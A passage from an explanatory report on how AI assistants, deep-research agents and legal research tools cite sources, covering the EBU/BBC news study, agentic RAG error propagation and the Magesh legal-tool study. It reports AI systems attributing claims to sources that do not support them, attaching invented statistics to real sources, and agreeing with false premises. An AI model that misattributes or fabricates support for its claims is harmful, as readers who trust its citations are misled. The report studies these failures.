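| ChatGPT | 678 | 24% | 35% | 20% |
| Copilot | 675 | 15% | 23% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 15% | 29% | 16% |

Gemini accounted for well over half of the significant sourcing issues, and excluding it lowers the overall rate from 31% to 18%. Yet Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. An assistant can evidently get most of its facts right and still leave readers unable to confirm them, so accuracy and sourcing need separate scores.

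Even the 31% figure covers more than misattributed claims, because it includes answers with no direct source. Gemini gave no direct source in 42% of its answers, and the study counted each of these as a significant sourcing issue. About another 30% of Gemini's answers had a direct source but still had a significant sourcing issue, which is roughly half of the answers with a direct source. These issues include invented links and unsuitable sources as well as real pages that do not support the claim.

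The examples show what such faults look like to someone who opens the links:

- Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal. The cited *Tagesschau* page contains no such description.
- ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF many figures on China's exports that did not appear in either of the sources it cited.
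- Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, which contained none of the information in the answer.
- Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that, "according to" the site, he had not made one.

The last of these is an unusual misattribution, because the assistant treated the absence of a report as a denial. An intelligence system could make the same mistake by taking an empty search result as evidence that no convoy had moved.

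Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that suggest thorough research but don't support the claims. Long source lists can have a similar effect. Perplexity attached 19 links to one answer about the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three in the text.

Direct quotations were also unreliable. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, and for Gemini the share was 20%. In one case Gemini added words to a remark from a Radio France programme. Exact matching against the broadcaster's own transcript would have caught the change.

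The prompt may partly explain Gemini's result. The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. In one answer it named NPR as a source, but none of the 11 sources it listed were from NPR. Raters noted unsupported or uncheckable statements about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU and BBC suggest that the request may have prompted this behaviour. If so, users who don't ask for a particular outlet would see less of it.

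The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, since they want regulators to hold AI companies to account and more control over how assistants use their work. Hiding the assistants' names could not remove a bias against AI answers in general, but it does make the large differences between assistants more credible, as does a second check of every significant issue. The questions came from real searches and were not chosen to be difficult. The organisers preferred topics the broadcasters had covered.

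### Newer tests

The assistants in the 2025 study have since changed. For example, ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced by October 2025. The BBC's own results suggest that such updates can help. The share of answers with a significant issue of any type fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. These figures include more than sourcing issues, so they do not show whether misattribution became rarer.

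The EBU was still using the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Two other tests from 2026 cover newer chatbots but measure different things. Forum AI, a startup, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and had its own model grade the answers for accuracy, bias and choice of sources. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also said that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that holds up, counting citations is a poor way to choose which answers to trust, but the finding rests on the judgement of a single model that Forum AI built itself.

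Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes an error by Gemini, which answered 12,210 when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. The fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. Both numbers were real and the subtraction was right, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. If Gemini had cited the official statistics, a reader who checked them would have found real figures on the right subject and would have had to redo the calculation to find the mistake.

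### How often people misquote their sources

Human authors also cite real sources for claims that the sources do not contain. Medical researchers have measured this since the 1980s by comparing claims in published papers with the sources cited for them. They call a mismatch a quotation error, even when the author paraphrased. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combines 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 quotations, and estimates that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

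About half of these, or an estimated 8.0% of quotations, are major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all. One author, for instance, claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors are slips such as writing "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, where an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another source. AI assistants also cite secondary sources. In the answer about Musk, Gemini relied on a Wikipedia page that attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article.

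Error rates vary widely between studies. The meta-analysis predicts that a new study of the same kind would find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The average has not improved over four decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier meta-analysis by the same two researchers, reported a higher total of 25.4%, but the two analyses counted quotations differently. For studies that reported only the number of references, the newer one estimates how many times authors quoted each reference, which makes the denominator larger. When Baethge and Jergas applied that method to the 28 older studies, the rate was 17.0%, almost the same as today's.

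The 31% rate for news assistants is about four times the 8% rate for medical authors, but the first is a share of whole answers and the second is a share of quotations. If each citation independently had an 8% chance of a major error, 34% of answers with five citations would contain at least one, and the assistants' sourcing would be about as good as that of medical authors. If each answer had only two citations, a 31% failure rate would mean that about 17% of the citations were bad, which is twice the human rate for major errors.

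The definitions also differ. The news study counts a missing source as a fault, whereas none of the medical studies measured how often authors left out a needed citation. Claims in medical papers are more technical than answers to news questions such as who hosts the World Cup, and authors have weeks to check them. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and documents, and have the same raters check every citation without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

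The human figures show that a citation doesn't prove a claim even in a carefully edited text, and that a system that misattributes a few per cent of its claims might do no worse than the medical literature. But human errors can be easier to resolve, because a reader who doubts a citation in a paper can ask the author which passage they had in mind. A model's account of its sources deserves caution, so the reader still has to open the document.

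## Errors carried forward when a system searches and summarises in several steps

Checking a citation is harder when the claim has passed through several rounds of notes before it reaches the report. Many systems now plan a task, search, take notes and search again with new queries before writing. Researchers call this agentic RAG, and several companies sell it as "deep research".

### One note, followed through

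Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agentic RAG, describe the process formally. The system keeps a working memory $\mathcal{M}_t$, which starts with the user's question. At each step $t$, the model chooses an action based on what the memory contains. If it searches, the system adds the passages it finds, $o_t$. If it reasons, the system adds its conclusion, $c_t$. In slightly simplified notation:

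$$\text{search:}\quad \mathcal{M}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}_t \cup \{o_t\} \qquad\qquad \text{reasoning:}\quad \mathcal{M}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}_t \cup \{c_t\}$$

The system stores passages and conclusions in the same memory, and nothing in the formula marks a conclusion as less reliable than a passage.

1. The first search returns reports A and B. The model writes the note "Fuel trucks arrived this week (A, B)", which is the same error as claim 3 in the depot summary.
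2. The model then searches for "units refuelling at the depot after the delivery". This query takes the delivery for granted.
3. The search returns report C, which describes vehicles queuing at the depot gate. It doesn't mention fuel, but it seems to fit, and the model notes "Vehicles are refuelling after the delivery (C)".
4. To save space, the system discards the passages and keeps the notes.
5. The model writes "The depot has received fuel and is supplying units" and cites reports A, B and C.

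The sentence now has three real sources, and none of them shows that any fuel arrived. The note that introduced the error doesn't appear in the report. If the model had written "six trucks of unknown type" in step 1, it might have searched for the type instead.

Mishra and colleagues describe how an unsupported claim can be reinforced when it becomes context for later searches and reasoning. They also warn that reformulated queries can drift from the user's question. Their account is conceptual and doesn't measure how often either happens.

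### Summaries of summaries

In report A, a local source expects fuel trucks within the week. A first note might say "Fuel trucks expected this week", a summary of the notes might say "Fuel arriving this week", and the final report might say "The depot is being resupplied". Each version is a plausible paraphrase of the one before, but report A doesn't support the final report's claim.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and used a judge model to compare the certainty of each sentence before and after. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences, it raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. If each round had independently affected 20% of the sentences,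 the figure after five rounds would have been 67%. It may have grown more slowly because many sentences had no hedge to lose. With the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite, so even a short chain can cause much of it.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that longer chains of translation distorted a text more. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models passed information to one another 100 times. Hedged language had a half-life of one step, but the statements it had qualified often survived. When a model then prepared the result for a human reader, the number of surviving elements rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. A final editing step can't restore a condition that is no longer in the text, so the system has to go back to the original passage to recover it.

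### A model reviewing its own notes

Many systems have the model review its own notes or draft. Mishra and colleagues point out that this relies on the model's own judgement, which can be wrong. A model that has misread "trucks" as "fuel trucks" may do so again, and if it reviews only the notes, without the source, it has no evidence of the mistake.

Suppose 10 of 100 notes are wrong. A reviewer that catches 80% of errors, whatever their cause, would leave 2. But if the model that wrote the notes also reviews them, and repeats its misreading in 7 of the 10 cases, 7 errors remain in a draft that has passed review. A separate checking model with the original passages in its prompt is less likely to repeat them.

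### Old answers that return as sources

Organisations often save finished reports where the system can search them. The next time an analyst asks about the depot, the search may return last week's report, which states plainly that the depot has received fuel. That report may well rank above reports A and B because it answers the question more directly. The system's own earlier mistake then looks like another source for the delivery.

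In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this kind of feedback with models from three companies and 1,019 questions. In each round, a model answered a question ten times using a set of web pages. The researchers then had a model expand one or more of the answers into articles, which became available as sources for the next round. In 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations, the answers became essentially the same.

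For example, researchers asked GPT-5.2 for the best streamers on the video site Twitch. At first it named xQc in half of its answers and often named Ninja. After five rounds it named xQc in every answer and no longer mentioned Ninja. A single article written by the model itself could be enough to start narrowing the answers, and models cited their own articles disproportionately even after the researchers controlled for quality. Without such articles, the answers didn't converge.

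The simulations measured lost variety rather than factual error, and Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer. They also added no new human-written pages, though doing so might have slowed the loss of variety. Both work for Graphite Growth, which has a tool for tracking prompts. Still, if models favour their own text, a stored misreading could have more influence than the evidence for it justifies.

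Storing answers can also be useful. In *Bidirectional RAG*, Chinthala (2025) tested a system that stores an answer only after checking its support, its citations and whether it adds anything new. Its average "coverage" was 41%, compared with 20% for standard RAG, and it stored 140 documents, while a system without checks stored 500. But if the checks missed the error in "have arrived", the system would still store it. Labelling stored answers as system output and not counting them as evidence would guard against this more directly.

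### How often errors carry forward

Experiments show that errors carry forward, but less often than the depot example might suggest. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors in three open-source research systems. These systems divide the work among agents, each a model with its own instructions and inputs. Searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

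For 20 questions, a judge model compared samples of each agent's output with the material that agent had received. In a separate check of 50 sentences, the method's verdicts matched human labels 76% of the time. The table shows results for Nvidia's AI-Q. "Mistakes" include citation faults as well as unsupported claims.

| Output in AI-Q | Samples with a mistake |
|---|---|
| Snippets from a single document | 3.8% |
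| Summaries of all documents found by a query | 62.0% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% |
| Orchestrator's output | 30.9% |

About 79% of the mistakes in the researcher's notes were unsupported claims, and more than half of the sampled sentences were unsupported. Combining several documents seems to be much riskier than extracting text from one. The researcher also ran on a weaker model than the orchestrator, which may explain part of the difference between the two.

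Only 14.8% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were traced to the researcher, while 84.7% were traced to the orchestrator. One reason is that many faulty notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing method works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If the orchestrator drops the citation from a claim that was already false in the notes, the error is attributed to the orchestrator alone, so the share of inherited errors is probably higher than 14.8%.

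Hirsch and colleagues found complete chains of error, including one in which a search agent fabricated a claim and the other agents passed it on unchanged. Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited its own notes in the final report instead of the source documents.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan et al., 2026) tested six research agents on 100 questions chosen because they tended to provoke hallucinations. In the five agents whose planning could be observed, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier false claim. If actions were independent, a 1% rate would still give a 50-action run about a 40% chance of including at least one such action. In Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run.

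Errors can also fade. In the mathematical model of *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), each agent's error score depends partly on the scores of earlier agents. If each agent inherits half of the previous agent's score and adds no new error, a score of 0.8 falls to 0.4 and then 0.2. The model's stability condition ensures this decay, so the model alone doesn't show that real systems recover.

### Audits of research agents

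*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search and research tools on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in various fields. The researchers called an answer to a debate question one-sided if it lacked either supporting or opposing statements. A judge model decided whether the listed sources supported each statement, and its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with human labels on 100 cases. The table gives results from August 2025.

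| Tool | One-sided answers to debate questions | Relevant statements with no supporting source | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
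| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5 did much better in its deep research mode than with ordinary web search, but Perplexity did worse. Perplexity's ordinary search tool left at most 47% of relevant statements unsupported. One-sided answers were common in every research mode. A leading question can slant the first query, and later queries may keep that slant.

Some of the exact figures need caution. Perplexity's answers averaged about six citations, more than half of them accurate, yet almost none of the relevant statements had support. This is possible if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant. Four of GPT-5 deep research's eight scores are either 87.5% or 12.5%, an odd coincidence for averages over hundreds of questions. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in its text and 50.3% in its table.

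In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC (2026) tested whether cited pages support a smaller share of a system's claims as it searches more. They used a judge model to compare claims with the pages cited for them. Across the 11 closed-source models they tested, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of claims. They then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two of the models.

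| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues describe the average fall of 42 percentage points as "approximately 42%" and attribute it to information overload. Part of it could come from how they matched claims to citations. A citation at the end of a passage also counted for the uncited sentences before it, so longer reports would score worse if they contained more such sentences. The test also didn't measure completeness, so a short report based on two calls could score well while leaving out most of the answer.

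Other tests give quite different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench, a test with 100 research tasks in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, whose tasks come from real Perplexity use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

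Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall, which also penalises uncited claims, at 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit often attached invented statistics to real sources, yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality. A general quality score can therefore hide very poor sourcing. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the full chain from a claim to its citation, the source passage and the source's reliability.

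### When several searches beat one

Searching in several steps clearly helps when the second query depends on the answer to the first. To find out who commands the unit guarding the depot, a system may need to identify the unit first and then search for its commander. A staff list that never mentions the depot would match the original question poorly.

Further searches can also find passages that the first one missed. In the earlier example, where an answer needs four passages, a single search finds all of them only 66% of the time. If the system could search once more for each missing passage, with the same 90% chance of success, the figure would rise to 96%. This assumes that the system can detect what is missing and that the second attempt is independent of the first, but repeating the same query would probably miss the same passage.

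Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, list stopping a search too early among the common errors, along with relying on search-result snippets without opening the page and ignoring contradictions between sources. Ignoring contradictions can waste the benefit of a further search.

A later search could find a report identifying the six trucks as water tankers, but the system would still have to use that report to correct its first note. Zhan and colleagues found that agents relied disproportionately on early results, even when later ones were more relevant. Agents also tended to overlook information that appeared in only a few passages. Among the most relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. The system could easily overlook a single report about water tankers if several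 others repeat the story of the fuel delivery.

Keeping the original passages available makes correction easier. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator snippets from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1% on 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised recall by about the same amount. The standard errors for recall were about 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Neither change noticeably reduced report quality.

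The system also has to be able to stop without an answer. Zhan and colleagues included 25 questions they had altered to have no answer. Gemini didn't correctly reject any of them in either of two runs. Salesforce's open-source agent rejected 80% but also failed to answer any of the 25 questions that did have answers.

None of these audits varied only the number of searches and measured both the completeness of the answers and the support for their claims, so they don't show how many searches are best. Running several searches is easiest to justify when the evidence is spread over linked documents, the system can tell what is still missing, and it can return to the original passages. When one report answers the question, further rounds have little benefit and create more chances for error.

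## Error rates measured in commercial legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial legal research tools in 2024. More than one in six of each tool's answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and for one tool the share was one in three. These errors occurred in a field that seems well suited to RAG, since publishers have kept court decisions and statutes in searchable databases since the 1970s and lawyers expect a citation for every proposition.

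The tools came from the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States. LexisNexis sells Lexis+ AI, which searches the company's whole collection of cases, statutes and commentary. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and sells AI-Assisted Research, which searches Westlaw's cases, statutes and regulations. It also sells Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides, checklists and articles written by the company's lawyers.

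### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a legal technology company that Thomson Reuters bought, said that its assistant CoCounsel did not make up facts. Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content and built-in checks. Magesh and colleagues found that none of the companies had published clear evidence for these claims.

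The word "linked" limits what LexisNexis promised. In LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Jeffrey Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer for legal products, explained that users can open a linked citation through a hyperlink, and that a citation has no link if the company could not validate it. The promise therefore covers whether the cited document exists, but not whether it supports the answer. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would satisfy this promise.

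Thomson Reuters used the word "hallucination" in more than one sense. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said in an interview about AI-Assisted Research that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". He was talking about models that make up cases and statutes, according to the fuller context LawNext later printed, and he added that with RAG the company did not often see a made-up case name. His statement could be true of a tool that regularly misreports real cases. But in a December 2023 press release, another Thomson Reuters executive defined hallucinations as plausible responses that are completely false, which can include misreported cases.

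Lawyers need a citation to do more than point to a real document. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that an authority must support the proposition for the right jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings, and that its current status also matters. Magesh and colleagues applied a similar standard when they counted a citation to overruled law as misattributed.

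### How the study worked

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to each tool, in four groups.

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a jurisdiction or date | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels. |
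| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

The researchers registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that they could not favour questions on which the tools had failed. They ran Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4 from 22 March to 22 April, and Westlaw's tool from 23 to 27 May. Every question had to be pasted into the commercial products by hand. GPT-4 received no documents and was instructed to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

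Legally trained raters then classified each answer as hallucinated (incorrect or misattributed), incomplete (a refusal, an irrelevant reply or a correct statement without the necessary citations) or accurate. One false statement made an answer incorrect, even if the statement had little to do with the question, so the study reports rates per answer. These rates combine false statements with bad citations, so none of them measures misattribution alone.

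To check the scoring, a fourth rater labelled 48 of the answers without seeing the first labels, working only from the written criteria. The two sets of labels agreed on 85.4% of them, or 41 answers. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The study reports a kappa of 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 37%. This level of agreement is enough to compare tools that differ by 15 percentage points, but a gap of two or three points would mean little.

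### The rates

The table uses the counts in the study's appendix. The last column leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without documents | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

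Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave 34 hallucinated answers, but Lexis was more reliable, with 131 accurate answers to Practical Law's 40. Of Practical Law's 74 complete answers, 34 were wrong or misattributed. Its collection of guides often lacked the answer, and its many refusals kept its overall hallucination rate down.

Magesh and colleagues conclude that the tools hallucinate less than GPT-4, and the fourth column supports this. But among complete answers, only Lexis was clearly better than GPT-4. Westlaw and Practical Law did not differ significantly from it, although they could draw on documents and GPT-4 could not. Westlaw's overall hallucination rate was lower mostly because it left more questions without a complete answer. GPT-4 gave 98 accurate answers and Westlaw gave 85, though this difference could be due to chance.

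This comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on a version of GPT-4, but with instructions that Thomson Reuters has not published. The instruction not to hedge may also have led GPT-4 to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Still, access to a very large, well-maintained legal database did not by itself make an answer more likely to be right.

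Results also varied by type of question. These are the shares of all answers that were hallucinated, again calculated from the appendix:

| Tool | General research | Jurisdiction or date | False premise | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 20% | 19% | 18% | 3% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 34% | 41% | 23% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 14% | 26% | 5% | 13% |
| GPT-4 without documents | 43% | 49% | 9% | 57% |

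Retrieving documents helped most on factual recall. GPT-4 named the wrong author for nine of ten opinions, while Lexis and Westlaw never named a wrong author but left most of the questions unanswered. A database record lists an opinion's author, but general research questions require the model to read and combine several documents, and the commercial tools made many more mistakes on these questions.

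GPT-4 did better than Lexis and Westlaw on questions with false premises, hallucinating on two of 22. The sample is too small for a firm ranking, but the result fits the earlier finding that a model with some documents in its prompt is less likely to abstain than a model with none.

### Why Lexis and Westlaw failed differently

All three commercial tools list the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each hallucinated answer with its sources and judge what caused the error. They could not see which parts of the documents the model had received. Some hallucinations had more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

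| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means that the search missed the most relevant sources. Lexis answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, by relying on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated term with similar wording. Another question, from bar exam practice, was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Practical Law retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The underlying issue was negligence, which the tool would have had to identify before searching.

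An inapplicable authority is a source from the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute, or one that is no longer good law. For example, Lexis answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule by citing a case about deadlines in tax court. A reasoning error occurs when the tool misreads a suitable source. Sycophancy means agreeing with a mistake in the user's question.

The two tools had similar trouble finding the right law, although the percentages suggest that Westlaw had the better search. Westlaw gave almost twice as many hallucinated answers in total, so multiplying each share by the tool's overall hallucination rate gives a fairer comparison. On that basis, poor retrieval contributed to about 8% of all Lexis's answers and 7% of Westlaw's, and inapplicable authority contributed to about 6% and 8%. Reasoning errors affected about 5% of Lexis's answers and 20% of Westlaw's, which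 accounts for most of the gap between their hallucination rates.

A buyer could not have predicted this from the vendors' descriptions, which emphasise trusted content. Better search would probably have helped Lexis most. Westlaw often retrieved relevant documents but misreported them, so its developers had more to gain from improving how the model read them.

### A judge who never existed

Two of the questions concerned Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional jurist. When asked for his notable opinions, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia, and cited it correctly. The answer then mentioned an appeal against "Judge Ellis's decision", which implied that Ellis, not Wilgarten, had written the opinion. Judge Brinkema actually wrote it. The opinion was not notable either, since the court did not publish it and only one later decision outside the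 case's own history cites it.

Magesh and colleagues think the search matched the question to the document because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the document uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words. The model then wrote about the document it was given. Lexis failed both questions about Wilgarten, while Westlaw and GPT-4 got both right.

The link in the answer worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's sense.

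### A party's words reported as the court's

Court opinions describe both sides' arguments before deciding between them, so a system that retrieves only part of an opinion may find an argument without the decision. An answer from Westlaw wrongly described *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* as recognising that a federal sentencing statute was unconstitutional. The defendant had made that argument, but the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected it.

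Another Westlaw answer stated that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The court was describing an announcement by Linden, the company being sued, and took no such position itself.

Westlaw's answer closely follows the wording of the *Bragg* opinion, so a check for matching text would probably accept it. The answer is wrong about who said the words, as in the earlier example of the militia's claim.

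Other answers stated the opposite of what the court had decided. Westlaw cited *Robers v. United States* for the idea that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money lent, but the Supreme Court held in that case that the lender has not.

### Overruled cases presented as good law

Lexis answered a question about searching a car without a warrant with a rule from *In re Arturo D.*, a California case. It presented the rule as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.*, as support. A lawyer who read *Lopez* would see that the answer was wrong, but one who only confirmed that the case was recent and still in force might well be reassured.

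The tool made a similar mistake with a Missouri law against sleeping on state land. It described the law as in force and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

One answer from Practical Law stated that the law could bar people under domestic violence restraining orders from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. According to the article it cited, the Fifth Circuit had found the relevant federal law unconstitutional. In June 2024, after the test, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The answer would now be much closer to the truth, but the article as written at the time still wouldn't support it.

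Numerous Westlaw answers stated a proposition from an overruled or reversed case without citing a source for it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that this was a side effect of a safety feature. Westlaw's KeyCite service puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point. The AI tool may have written its answer first and added citations in a second pass, leaving out any flagged case. In the answers they labelled, the researchers never saw Westlaw cite a flagged case, though it sometimes discussed one.

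One example is a question about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court that is hearing one kind of claim decide related claims as well. Westlaw's answer stated the rule with a proper citation, then added an exception without one. The exception's wording appeared in a search result below the answer, in a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point.

Magesh and colleagues inferred the mechanism from the outputs and could not inspect the software. If they are right, the filter kept the superseded law but removed the red flag that would have told a lawyer to doubt the exception. Filtering out superseded text before the model writes, as in the example of the depot's route orders, would avoid this, although a case overruled on one point can still be good law on others.

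### The dispute over Westlaw

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the latter. LawNext said Ask Practical Law AI was not comparable with the Lexis product. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law was not intended for research in primary law and said AI-Assisted Research was the right tool.

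Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, gave the critics an example when he put one of the study's questions to Westlaw's research tool. The study had asked Practical Law why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the decision on same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), Practical Law attributed the supposed dissent to her views on international copyright. Westlaw's tool correctly replied that she had not dissented. Neither Practical Law's answer nor Lexis's answer based on *Casey* affected the measured rates, because the researchers had asked both questions before they assembled the benchmark.

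LexisNexis disputed the study's hallucination rate but also used the study in its marketing. Pfeifer told LawNext that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate and that the researchers had used a wider definition of hallucination. The company promoted the first version of the study under the title *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* and advertised that its tool had been accurate more than three times as often as its rival's.

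Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers ran all 202 questions on Westlaw within a week. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that Westlaw's research tool had twice the accuracy of Practical Law but also twice the share of hallucinated answers. Thomson Reuters had correctly predicted that the tool would answer more questions correctly.

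### Were the questions too hard?

Thomson Reuters published a reply by Dahn, who welcomed the study's aims but disputed its result. The company had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions and found it accurate about 90% of the time. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the researchers had included types of question that Westlaw's customers rarely or never ask. He also noted that the company warns of occasional inaccuracies on the tool's home page.

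He had a point about the questions, since few lawyers ask a research tool about stolen sunlight. Magesh and colleagues made the benchmark deliberately hard and state that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. The researchers designed the study to test the advertised claim that RAG had solved the problem, and a hard benchmark is suitable for that.

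However, unusual questions cannot explain the whole gap. Westlaw's hallucination rate was at least 17% in each of the four groups of questions, so no mixture of them would bring it down to 10%. Twenty of the general questions were ordinary ones about well-established legal rules, such as the fair use factors. In this small sample, Westlaw hallucinated on nine questions, GPT-4 on one and Lexis on none.

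Strict marking does not explain the error rates. The raters failed any case citation with a formatting error, which lawyers might find too strict, but this rule affected only ten questions. Without them, Westlaw's rate would be 32% and Lexis's would still be 17%.

Both figures could be correct if customers ask easier questions than any of the study's groups, or if Thomson Reuters's graders accepted answers with minor errors. Nobody outside the company can check either explanation, because it has not published the questions, the answers or the grading rules. Even by the company's own figure, about one answer in ten is inaccurate, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero" unless only invented cases count as hallucinations.

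### Did longer answers cause the difference?

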